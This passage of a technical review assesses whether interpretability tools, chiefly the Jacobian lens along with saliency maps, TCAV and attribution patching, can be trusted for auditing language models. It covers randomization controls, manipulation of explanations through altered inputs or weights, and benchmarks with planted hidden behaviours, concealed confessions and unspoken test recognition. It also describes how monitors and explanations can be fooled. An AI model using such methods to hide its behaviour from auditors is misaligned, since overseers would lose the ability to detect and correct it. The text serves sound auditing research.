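They concede that a standard correction would remove those correlations. In their more serious examples, an effect is large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. They trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of a review from BERT's activations, and did the same for 100 randomized copies. The classifiers easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

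The random networks succeeded because the word embeddings already contain much of the information. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized its other layers. A linear map from the embeddings of place names explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a map from the output of the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. A map from the trained model's final layers explained more, so the model had learned some geography beyond what the embeddings held, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

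Both kinds of mistake are possible with the Jacobian lens. An auditor who reads 25 words at each of 60 layers and 500 positions sees 750,000 words. If an alarming word appeared by chance once in every 100,000, seven or eight would turn up in a harmless transcript. The word "shutdown" could appear in the lens's output for an email about a shutdown because its embedding is still in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues avoided much of this second problem in their main comparison of lenses because the prompts did not contain the target concepts.

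### Random directions as a control

TCAV includes a randomization control that compares a concept's direction with directions learned from random pictures. The control randomizes the concept but keeps the trained model, so it tests whether the concept's direction matters more consistently than an arbitrary one, but not whether the model learned to use that direction.

Even a network with random weights could pass this test. Suppose a layer feeds directly into the zebra score through random weights, so that nearly every concept vector scores exactly 0 or 1. If striped pictures differ consistently from other pictures, the 500 retrained vectors will be similar and most will get the same score, so the scores will differ consistently from 0.5 even though the weights are random. Repeating the whole procedure on several randomized networks would show how often this happens.

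Random directions are too weak a control for interventions with J-lens vectors. Researchers build these vectors to affect the output, so the vector for any word should usually have a larger effect than a random direction. The control for the blackmail scenario should therefore use the J-lens vectors of unrelated words that are about equally active on the same prompts.

Attribution patching needs the randomization test less, because researchers can check its estimates against real patches in the trained model. If they do run the test, they should exclude activations that are identical in both prompts. In the sentence about John and Mary, every position before the changed name scores zero regardless of the weights. Including those positions would inflate the agreement between the trained and randomized models, much as black pixels do for images of digits.

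### A test for the lens's word list

A full test of the Jacobian lens would use prompts with a known hidden concept, such as "spider" in the question about the animal that spins webs, and record how often that concept appears near the top of the lens's word list. The list depends on the activation h, the averaged Jacobian J and the unembedding W_U, and researchers can randomize each one while keeping the other two fixed.

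| What to randomize | What changes | Meaning if "spider" stays | Meaning if "spider" disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned part of the averaged Jacobian | J | The logit lens can already read the word | The readout needs the trained slopes |
| The later layers, followed by refitting the lens | J | Skip connections and random layers are enough to carry the word | The readout depends on what the later layers learned |
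| The earlier layers, keeping the embeddings and the original lens | h | The word comes from the prompt's own tokens or from a bias in the lens | The readout depends on what the earlier layers computed |
| The unembedding, by shuffling which word belongs to which row | W_U | The code or the scoring is probably faulty | The lens behaves as it should |

Randomizing the later layers changes only J, because the model computes the activation before it reaches them. This test is still worth running alongside scrambling J directly. A scrambled J can keep the size of the trained one, which makes the comparison fair, while random layers show what the architecture provides by itself. If "spider" still appears with random layers but not with a scrambled J, the random layers probably contribute so little that the lens has become the logit lens.

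The logit lens is the right baseline for both tests because a randomized Jacobian lens may still produce sensible words in late layers. The number to report is how much more often the trained lens finds the hidden concept than the logit lens and the randomized versions do.

The row about earlier layers is probably the most useful one for auditors. A claim that a model has recognised a test, or is thinking about blackmail, implies that the model has worked something out. If "fake" appeared in the readout just as often when the earlier layers were randomized, the readout would not support that claim.

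Shuffling the unembedding should always remove the right word, but it also measures how many false alarms to expect. JADR checks the top 100 words at every layer against a list of 170. If each listed word were a single token in a vocabulary of 150,000, a shuffled readout would produce about 0.11 matches per layer, or about four per prompt in a model with 36 layers. Showing human auditors both real and shuffled lists, without telling them which are real, would show how often they see a threat in unrelated words.

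Méloux and colleagues provide a simple way to judge the results. If B randomized versions produce scores of their own, then

p = (1 + number of randomized scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized versions, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the trained lens and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does. Scrambling a matrix takes almost no computation. Refitting a lens for each of 20 random models should also be feasible, since a lens built from ten texts already works well.

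The lens passes the test only if the trained version produces the right words and the randomized versions do not. As with saliency maps, a change in the output alone is not enough.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test for the lens's word lists. Murphy and Brostow's experiment with random layers comes closest, but it tested how word vectors relate to one another, not which words an activation produces. In a narrower check, Gurnee and colleagues compared the model organism that exploited biased reward models with a version that had no such objective, and showed that the words "reward" and "bias" depended on what the model had learned. In one way this comparison is more demanding than full randomization, because both models still work and differ only in the training under investigation.

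## Changing the explanation without changing the behaviour

The third objection to saliency maps is that someone can manipulate them, changing the explanation while hardly changing the model's behaviour. A regulator who checks whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex could then clear a biased model that makes the same decisions as it did before the manipulation.

When an explanation changes but the model's answer doesn't, the new explanation may still be correct, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. It is wrong if the model still relies on the same features as before but the explanation identifies different ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the features and see whether the answer changes.

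Altering the input, altering the weights, or ordinary training can change the explanation. An altered input affects one explanation at a time, while altered weights can affect every explanation an auditor computes. Ordinary training can change explanations without anyone intending it, so it matters even when the auditor trusts the developer.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed each pixel too little for a person to notice and kept the network's label the same. Even after random changes, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. This figure exaggerates the visible damage, since the overall shape of the map mostly survived. Changes designed to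 move the map had a much larger effect, in one case shifting the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but still vulnerable.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the map match a target they chose. For example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They did this for six explanation methods, with 100 photographs each. The predicted label never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

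Their explanation is curvature. Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so a change of 0.01 in each input has reversed the map. The inputs that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for smooth networks, with the gradient scaled to length 1:

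change in gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

A ReLU network has a sharp corner wherever a unit switches on or off. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve only while computing the map reduces the curvature. This recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs and made new manipulations harder. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes.

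Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the map is correct at both inputs, because it gives the true slope at each. They attribute the fragility to the network. This is a fair defence of the map as a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads the map as the reason for a diagnosis.

This argument applies to attribution patching, latent attribution and TCAV, because they all compute a gradient at the input under study. It doesn't apply to the Jacobian lens's matrix, which researchers compute beforehand from other texts. Changing the prompt can alter the activation the lens is applied to, but not the matrix itself.

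### Changes to the weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three image classifiers to produce misleading maps. They pushed Grad-CAM's highlights to the edge of the picture on 82 to 97 percent of 10,000 test images, by a threshold they set themselves. The classifiers' accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Swapping the maps for an elephant and a fire engine was harder. It worked on 76 and 88 percent of images for the two objects in ResNet50, but on at most 4 percent in DenseNet121. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization test, so passing it is no evidence that a method resists manipulation.

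Heo and colleagues also checked whether retraining had changed which parts of the picture the network relied on. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original map, the prediction of one retrained network fell almost exactly as the original network's did. Removing pixels in the order given by the new map lowered the prediction less than removing them at random. The retrained network still relied on the same parts of the picture, so the new map was wrong.

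Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found the same weakness in BERT language models. They altered models so that gradients would point to the first word of the text, whatever it was. The altered models gave the same answers as the originals for 99 percent of film reviews and 98 percent of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

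| Task | Method | First word ranked top, original model | First word ranked top, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews | SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Film reviews | Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | Gradient times input | 0.6% | 98.3% |
| Sentence pairs | SmoothGrad | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| Sentence pairs | Integrated gradients | 0.3% | 2.5% |

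In another case, the model had learned a strong gender bias in classifying biographies as a surgeon's or a physician's. After the alteration, gradient times input ranked the first word highest in 97 percent of biographies, up from 6 percent, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. An auditor who relied on these scores would have had little chance of noticing the bias.

Integrated gradients resisted the alteration well here, but under a stronger version it ranked the first word highest for 48 percent of film reviews.

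The evidence on SmoothGrad conflicts. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 points of top-five accuracy to mislead it on photographs, whereas Wang and colleagues misled it on text with almost no loss of accuracy. A likely reason is that averaging cancels slopes that vary between noisy copies of an input but keeps slopes that all the copies share. By the same reasoning, averaging over a thousand texts should protect the Jacobian lens from erratic slopes but not from a misleading slope that appears in every text.

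### Outputs do not determine slopes

A function's values can stay almost the same while its slope changes completely. The functions x and x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differ by more than 0.001, but the first has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of the second swings between −9 and 11. Their average slopes from 0 to 1 are almost the same. Integrated gradients uses an average of this kind, so it is harder to manipulate in this way.

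There is even more freedom in directions along which the data never vary. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and income:

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The gradient exposes the discrimination. Now suppose the bank also records the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing any decision:

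score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax

The financial features now have by far the steepest slopes, and gender looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. For any classifier and any suitably scaled target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. For photographs, D is the number of pixel values and d is thought to be much smaller, so d/D should be small. Training determines the gradient only in directions along the surface.

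They altered image classifiers so that their maps took the shape of the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network produced false maps with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

The theorem also suggests repairing the explanations by discarding the part of the gradient that points off the surface. In the loan example, this gives both models the same explanation. On images, it made the maps considerably more robust, even against manipulations aimed at the repaired method. However, the repair requires estimating the surface first. That took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a dataset of very small photographs, and it is unlikely to be easier for a large language model's activations.

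### A shift common to every class

The softmax function allows another change in the gradient, and this one preserves the behaviour on every possible input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore changes each logit's gradient by ∇g(x) but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

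Suppose the logit for "cat" is 3x₁ and the logit for "dog" is 2x₂. Adding 10x₃ to both changes the gradient for "cat" from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 10). The third pixel now looks most important, although it has no effect on the probabilities.

This freedom disappears when researchers differentiate a quantity in which the shift cancels, such as the loss or a difference between two logits. OpenAI's latent attribution uses the loss, and Nanda's example of attribution patching uses a logit difference, so the shift affects neither. It does affect TCAV if the class score is a single logit, because a common shift could reverse the sign of the slope. Srinivas and Fleuret add that models with similar losses can still have very different loss gradients, so using the loss removes only this source of ambiguity.

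They also ask why ordinary gradients look so sensible if they could be almost anything. They hypothesize that a classifier's logits implicitly encode a description of typical images of each class, and that the gradients reflect this description. In their experiments, training that improved the description made gradients more explanatory, and training that worsened it made them less so. If they are right, a clear map may show what cats look like in general more than why the network classified a particular image as a cat.

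### What carries over to the Jacobian lens

The softmax argument applies to the last step of a language model. Suppose someone adds the same vector u to every row of the unembedding W_U. Every logit then changes by the same amount, so the model's probabilities stay the same on every prompt. The J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U J, so each of them moves by the same vector:

s = uᵀJ

For a given activation, every word's lens score changes by the same amount, so the order of the words stays the same. The change therefore doesn't affect an auditor who only reads the list, but it can mislead one who uses the vectors themselves, as the earlier example with "spider" and "web" shows when s is (3, 0).

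| | Original vectors | Shifted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| "Spider" | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| "Web" | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Scores for the activation (1, 2) | 6 and 3 | 9 and 6 |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Leading word after ablating "spider" | "web", by 1 | "spider", by 1.5 |

The ablation results differ because removing the activation's component along (0, 3) leaves (1, 0), while removing its component along (3, 3) leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The two models behave identically on every prompt, yet ablation suggests that "spider" matters in one model and remains after the ablation in the other.

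Sparse decompositions change too. The activation (0, 6) is exactly twice the original "spider" vector. With the shifted vectors, the best approximation without negative coefficients is (3, 3), which captures only half of the squared length. The share of an activation that lies in the J-space therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of u. A swap moves the activation along the difference between two J-lens vectors. The shift doesn't affect that difference, but it can change how far the activation moves.

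If the later layers, rather than the unembedding, produce the shift, it also changes the length by which the final normalization divides, which rescales all the scores. The ranking of the words stays the same, but their probabilities change slightly, so the behaviour is no longer exactly preserved.

Auditors who compare cosines between models, or report decompositions, should first subtract the average J-lens vector from each J-lens vector. This removes any shift common to all the vectors, because the average shifts by the same amount.

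The freedom in the loan example carries over differently. The misleading slopes there change the score of each feature, but slope times value, added up over the features, still gives the original total:

400.1 × income − 1,000 × 0.4 × income = 0.1 × income

A J-lens score is a sum of this kind over the coordinates of the activation. If all activations at a layer lay in a flat subspace through zero, changing the slopes outside it would alter the J-lens vectors but not the word list for any real activation. Real activations probably don't fit such a subspace exactly, so the word list is only partly protected. Still, this suggests that the word list would be harder to falsify than the directions used for steering and ablation.

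Neither argument rules out deliberate evasion. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) found that someone could make a lens-based monitor on small open models miss harmful requests.

### Altered concept pictures in TCAV

Unlike saliency maps, TCAV uses a set of pictures to define a concept. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered only these pictures, by amounts that are hard to see. They left the model and the photographs under study alone, so the model's behaviour could not change.

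They used the version of TCAV that averages slopes. Before the alteration, the score for "striped" in zebra photographs ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across four layers of an image classifier. Afterwards it was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, low enough to suggest that stripes hardly matter. They could also raise scores, making corgis and dumbbells appear important for recognising honeycombs. Pictures altered for one network also lowered the scores in two networks with different designs, except at one layer.

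Random noise in the concept pictures reduced the score at one layer from 0.90 to 0.62 but barely affected the scores at the other three. So TCAV can be brittle even without an attacker, though not at every layer. Because many researchers may reuse the same collection of pictures, Brown and Kvinge call it a single point of failure. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a later paper, presents another attack on TCAV.

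TCAV may also help to detect tampering. Kim and colleagues altered unrelated images until a network classified them as zebras, and found that the altered images' TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra photographs. A monitor could raise an alarm when the scores look unusual.

The texts used to fit a Jacobian lens play a role similar to that of the concept pictures. An auditor can choose the texts and fit the lens independently to avoid relying on someone else's collection.

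### Training that nobody aimed at the readout

Developers often retrain language models for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and this can change what an auditor reads from their activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the assistant that Anthropic trained from it. Both models read a message from a user whose pain was gone after taking either a normal dose of Tylenol or a dangerous overdose. In the assistant, the lens listed "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose before the end of the user's message. In the base model, it listed words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. In comparisons of this kind, the two models then gave similar answers.

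In another test, both models were told not to think about an unrelated concept, then copied a sentence perfectly. The concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 percent of the assistant's trials and 17 percent of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82 percent and 30 percent.

These differences aren't necessarily errors, because the two models may process the text differently. But they show that an auditor can't infer from a word's absence in the readout that a model will fail to act on the concept. The base model's readout gave no sign of danger while the model read about the overdose, yet the model responded much as the assistant did.

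A readout can even get worse while behaviour becomes safer. Mosafer trained a model with half a billion parameters on examples of refusals. The model learned to refuse, but the lens's ability to separate dangerous prompts from safe ones fell to chance. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because the model is very small and the score depends on a fixed list of words.

The best evidence on the other side is an experiment called counterfactual reflection training. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks and interrupted it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and an answer based on Anthropic's published principles for the model. They trained the model only on these answers, not on how to continue the task.

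After this training, the model behaved measurably better on tasks without any interruption. The readout during these tasks contained words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". Ablating the new representations largely reversed the improvement, which connects the change in the readout to the change in behaviour. If the readout merely reflected what the model had learned to say about itself, the training should have added such words to the readout without changing the behaviour.

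This is much stronger evidence than a readout alone, but it shows only that the link can survive one kind of training that wasn't meant to break it. The result also means that developers can put reassuring words into the readout by training a model to talk about its principles. After such training, the word "honest" in a readout should be treated as weak evidence until an ablation shows that the model's behaviour depends on it.

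### What an auditor can check

A basic check is whether an explanation stays much the same after changes that shouldn't matter. For a language model, an auditor can reword the prompt without changing its meaning and count how often the words or features ranked most important stay near the top. The auditor can also briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated text, confirm that it behaves as before, and recompute the measure. For the Jacobian lens, this means refitting the matrix, because using the old matrix on the changed model could itself cause a difference in the results.

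Unstable explanations deserve little weight, but an explanation may still be false even if it passes a stability check. The maps of Heo and colleagues were consistently misleading across thousands of images. Adding random noise to the weights did not expose the tampering either, because the manipulated network's accuracy changed much as the original's did and the maps did not become radically more or less misleading. Stability checks are therefore better at finding fragile explanations than at finding deliberate deception.

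Checking an explanation against interventions is a more demanding test. An auditor can make a large enough change to the feature that the explanation identifies as important, then do the same to features it ranks low and compare the effects. In the pixel-removal test, this comparison exposed the false maps even though the network's accuracy looked normal. The auditor should measure effects in probabilities or differences between logits, because a single logit can change without any change in behaviour.

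The intervention also has to be realistic. In the altered loan model, a real applicant whose income is higher by 1 also pays 0.4 more in tax. Making both changes raises the score by only 0.1, whereas changing an applicant from female to male raises it by 1.8. Raising income alone by 1 raises the score by 400.1, which seems to confirm the misleading gradient, but no real applicant could differ in that way. For a language model, replacing an activation with one from another real prompt is safer in this respect than adding or removing a large multiple of a J-lens vector, which may produce an activation that the later layers never receive in normal use.

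## Tests in which the right answer is known

An auditor can discard a measure that fails the checks for saturation, randomized weights or manipulation, but passing those checks does not show that a measure is correct. Fresh random noise passes the randomization test, and the misleading maps that Heo and colleagues produced were consistent across thousands of images. To find out how often a measure is right, researchers have to build a model that relies on something known, then check whether the measure finds it.

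### Planted cues in X-rays and photographs

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. They tested whether saliency maps or TCAV would reveal this reliance.

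They built such networks by adding a cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They considered a network reliant if its prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and a control if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for all three cues. They did this for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

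If a network relies on the cue, an ideal map would highlight only the cue. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between that ideal map and the actual maps of tagged images. Values from 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate resemblance.

| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, control network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, control network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
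| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal in the control network than in the one that relied on the tag. Without the controls, these maps would have looked successful. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization test, was the best at finding the tag but also gave the strongest false alarms. No method reliably revealed a blurred background.

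An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps of networks that relied on the tag and those of control networks had a similarity of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these maps would reveal this reliance to her. The low similarities are hard to interpret, because two sound networks from separate training runs might differ just as much. In contrast to Adebayo and colleagues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal cues nobody suspected.

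TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it did not find reliance on the cue in the control networks. When they supplied only the ordinary concepts, its scores for reliant and control networks did not differ significantly, so TCAV can only confirm reliance on a cue the user already suspects.

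They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people knew to look for a cue. It fell to 2 only for people who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible cues. The explanations made people more doubtful, but rarely doubtful enough to reject the classifier.

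### Cues that a network has to use

A network that responds to a tag may use other features as well, so expecting an ideal map to highlight only the tag may be too strict. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by randomizing the labels. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, gave each photograph one of two labels at random, and altered only the photographs with the first label. Some alterations added a watermark, and others changed the blur, brightness, hue or noise in part of the picture. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network that labeled well over 50 percent of new photographs correctly had to be using the alteration.

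Of the 100 networks trained this way, 70 percent reached an accuracy above 95 percent. In those networks, nearly all of a map's score should fall in the region where the alteration can appear. SHAP, which divides credit among features using an idea from game theory, did best of the five methods, ahead of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. It put 69 percent of the score in that region. The region covered 40 percent of the picture on average, so a random map would have put 40 percent there.

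The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, although the network could use its absence as evidence for the other label. Attribution graphs have a similar gap because they omit inactive features. Most maps also barely changed as a network's accuracy rose during training, even though a more accurate network must rely more on the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, in which developers train similar models that have to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. Researchers can do this for language models with model organisms, though it is harder to force a language model to rely on a single feature.

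### Attribution patching on MIB

Attribution patching has a benchmark of its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for locating the parts of a language model that perform a task. Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the activations carried by the others with activations from a different input, and runs the model. If m is the difference between two answers' logits, then

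faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 in the empty one and 4 with the chosen circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for ten sizes of circuit, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, so that a method cannot win through a lucky choice of size.

Attribution methods, which include attribution patching, did best, along with methods that learn which connections to remove. The tasks were arithmetic, choosing between names, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The faithfulness score comes from real interventions rather than a planted answer. But Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the names task with a circuit they had specified, so they could mark each connection in that model right or wrong.

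These results support the earlier evidence that a rough gradient estimate can be good enough for ranking, but they don't show that a gradient can identify the meaning of what it finds. A second part of MIB tests methods that look for a known variable inside an activation. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this test than the activation's raw coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a later competition built on the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions to find such variables. Some variables may therefore not lie along a single direction, which would be a problem for a J-lens vector.

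### Auditing agents with different tools

MIB predates the Jacobian lens, and the evidence on the lens is less settled. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a comparison in which an investigator agent read six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. The agent could query one tool at any token, which returned either the Jacobian lens's top 25 words at a single layer, sparse autoencoder features, or descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), depending on the condition. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of its evidence.

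The agent with the lens did modestly better than the one with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched the agent with NLA descriptions on four of the six transcripts. This is a good result for a tool that takes little computation.

In one of the other two transcripts, the model saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for a random odd number, it answered 42. The lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called suggestive but far from conclusive. The agent scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with NLA descriptions. In the other transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. The agent rejected this claim because the lens listed no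 Russian words that early. Its average for the transcript was 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with NLA descriptions.

The correct answers came from earlier work with NLAs, so the lens loses points whenever the two tools disagree, even if the NLA is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the Russian case, nobody planted the belief, so the lens may have missed it or the NLA may have invented it. The comparison also doesn't include an agent that reads only the transcript. In another of the six cases, the model writes that the answer is 24 but that it will state 48, so an agent could probably judge some claims about that conflict from the transcript alone.

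*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has both known answers and a baseline without tools, but it does not include the Jacobian lens or any other derivative-based measure. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

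| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, but it is unclear from these results whether it improves enough to help an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, which underused them, mistook noise for signal or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An auditor with a list of 25 loosely related words could easily have the same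 trouble.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which includes the Jacobian lens among its tools, likewise argues that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the model. Success on one such model is therefore limited evidence about behaviours that nobody planted.

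### Silent hints

A reader of the review that Anthropic commissioned ran a more direct test and set the criteria for success in advance. The model organism follows hints in its prompt without mentioning them, and each case has a label for whether it did so. The reader applied a published Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with a standard text classifier that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

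| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.746 |
| Word counts | 0.690 |
| Jacobian lens on the same questions without hints | 0.591 |

The lens did better than word counts, but not by the margin the reader had required in advance, so it is not yet clear that an auditor would learn more from the lens than from the text.

In the last row, the questions contain no hints but keep the labels of their hinted versions, so a detector of hint-following should score 0.5. The lens scores 0.591, with a confidence interval of 0.532 to 0.659, which is entirely above 0.5. Part of its success may therefore come from properties of the questions, such as their difficulty, that make the model more likely to follow a hint. The reader counts 0.591 as chance and takes it as evidence that the lens does not invent hidden behaviour, which is broadly reassuring because the reviewer had expected many false positives.

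When the reader removed the model's written reasoning, the lens scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random passages of the same length. The lens's signal therefore doesn't depend specifically on the written reasoning, although either removal eliminates most of its advantage over guessing.

### Unspoken recognition of a test

Developers especially want to detect whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues compared their score, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", between evaluations and real use. Ten of 16 evaluation suites scored above ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The other six are hard to call errors, because we can't tell from a prompt's source whether the model recognised it as a test.

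*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a label for each prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while keeping the sign. It added the sign to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and to 14.8 percent in real conversations. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset where they tried this, which is good evidence that the sign reflects whether the model believes it is being tested.

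The researchers built 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, using different word lists. They fitted the lens on the original model so that the lens could not have learned what the sign meant. The strongest results came from the last token before the model began its reasoning. The table gives each score's AUC for predicting the sign, where 0.5 is chance, as with SafetyAUC.

| Prompts | Anthropic's two-word score | Longer word lists |
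|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Harmful requests with added signs of a test (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Agent tasks with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The longer lists compare words such as "exam", "graded" and "benchmark" with words such as "deployment", "customer" and "real". The best linear classifier had a median AUC of 0.661, and the best activation oracle had 0.632. The researchers conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken recognition.

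Anthropic's score may have done badly partly because its word list suits a different kind of test. The model organism adds its sign mainly when a prompt resembles an exam question. Its use of the sign correlated positively with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question (0.42), but slightly negatively with remarks that the user intended to evaluate it (−0.09). The words "fictional" and "simulation" fit an invented blackmail scenario better than a multiple-choice question. An auditor who uses a word list from one kind of test on another should expect similar failures.

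The median of 0.717 also somewhat overstates the lens's performance, because it is for the best of the 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions, which the researchers chose using the same labels. On the reasoning puzzles, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, far better than the lens. Without those puzzles, the median for the longer lists falls to 0.657.

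### Statements known to be true or false

Researchers can also test the lens on facts, because they know which statements are false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words related to falsity in the readout while a model repeats a false statement. In the original model, the count was well above a baseline with no stated fact, as expected. In a model trained on documents that present false facts as true, the words still appeared for other false statements, but not for the ones it had learned. The lens therefore distinguishes between cases that researchers have good reason to expect to differ.

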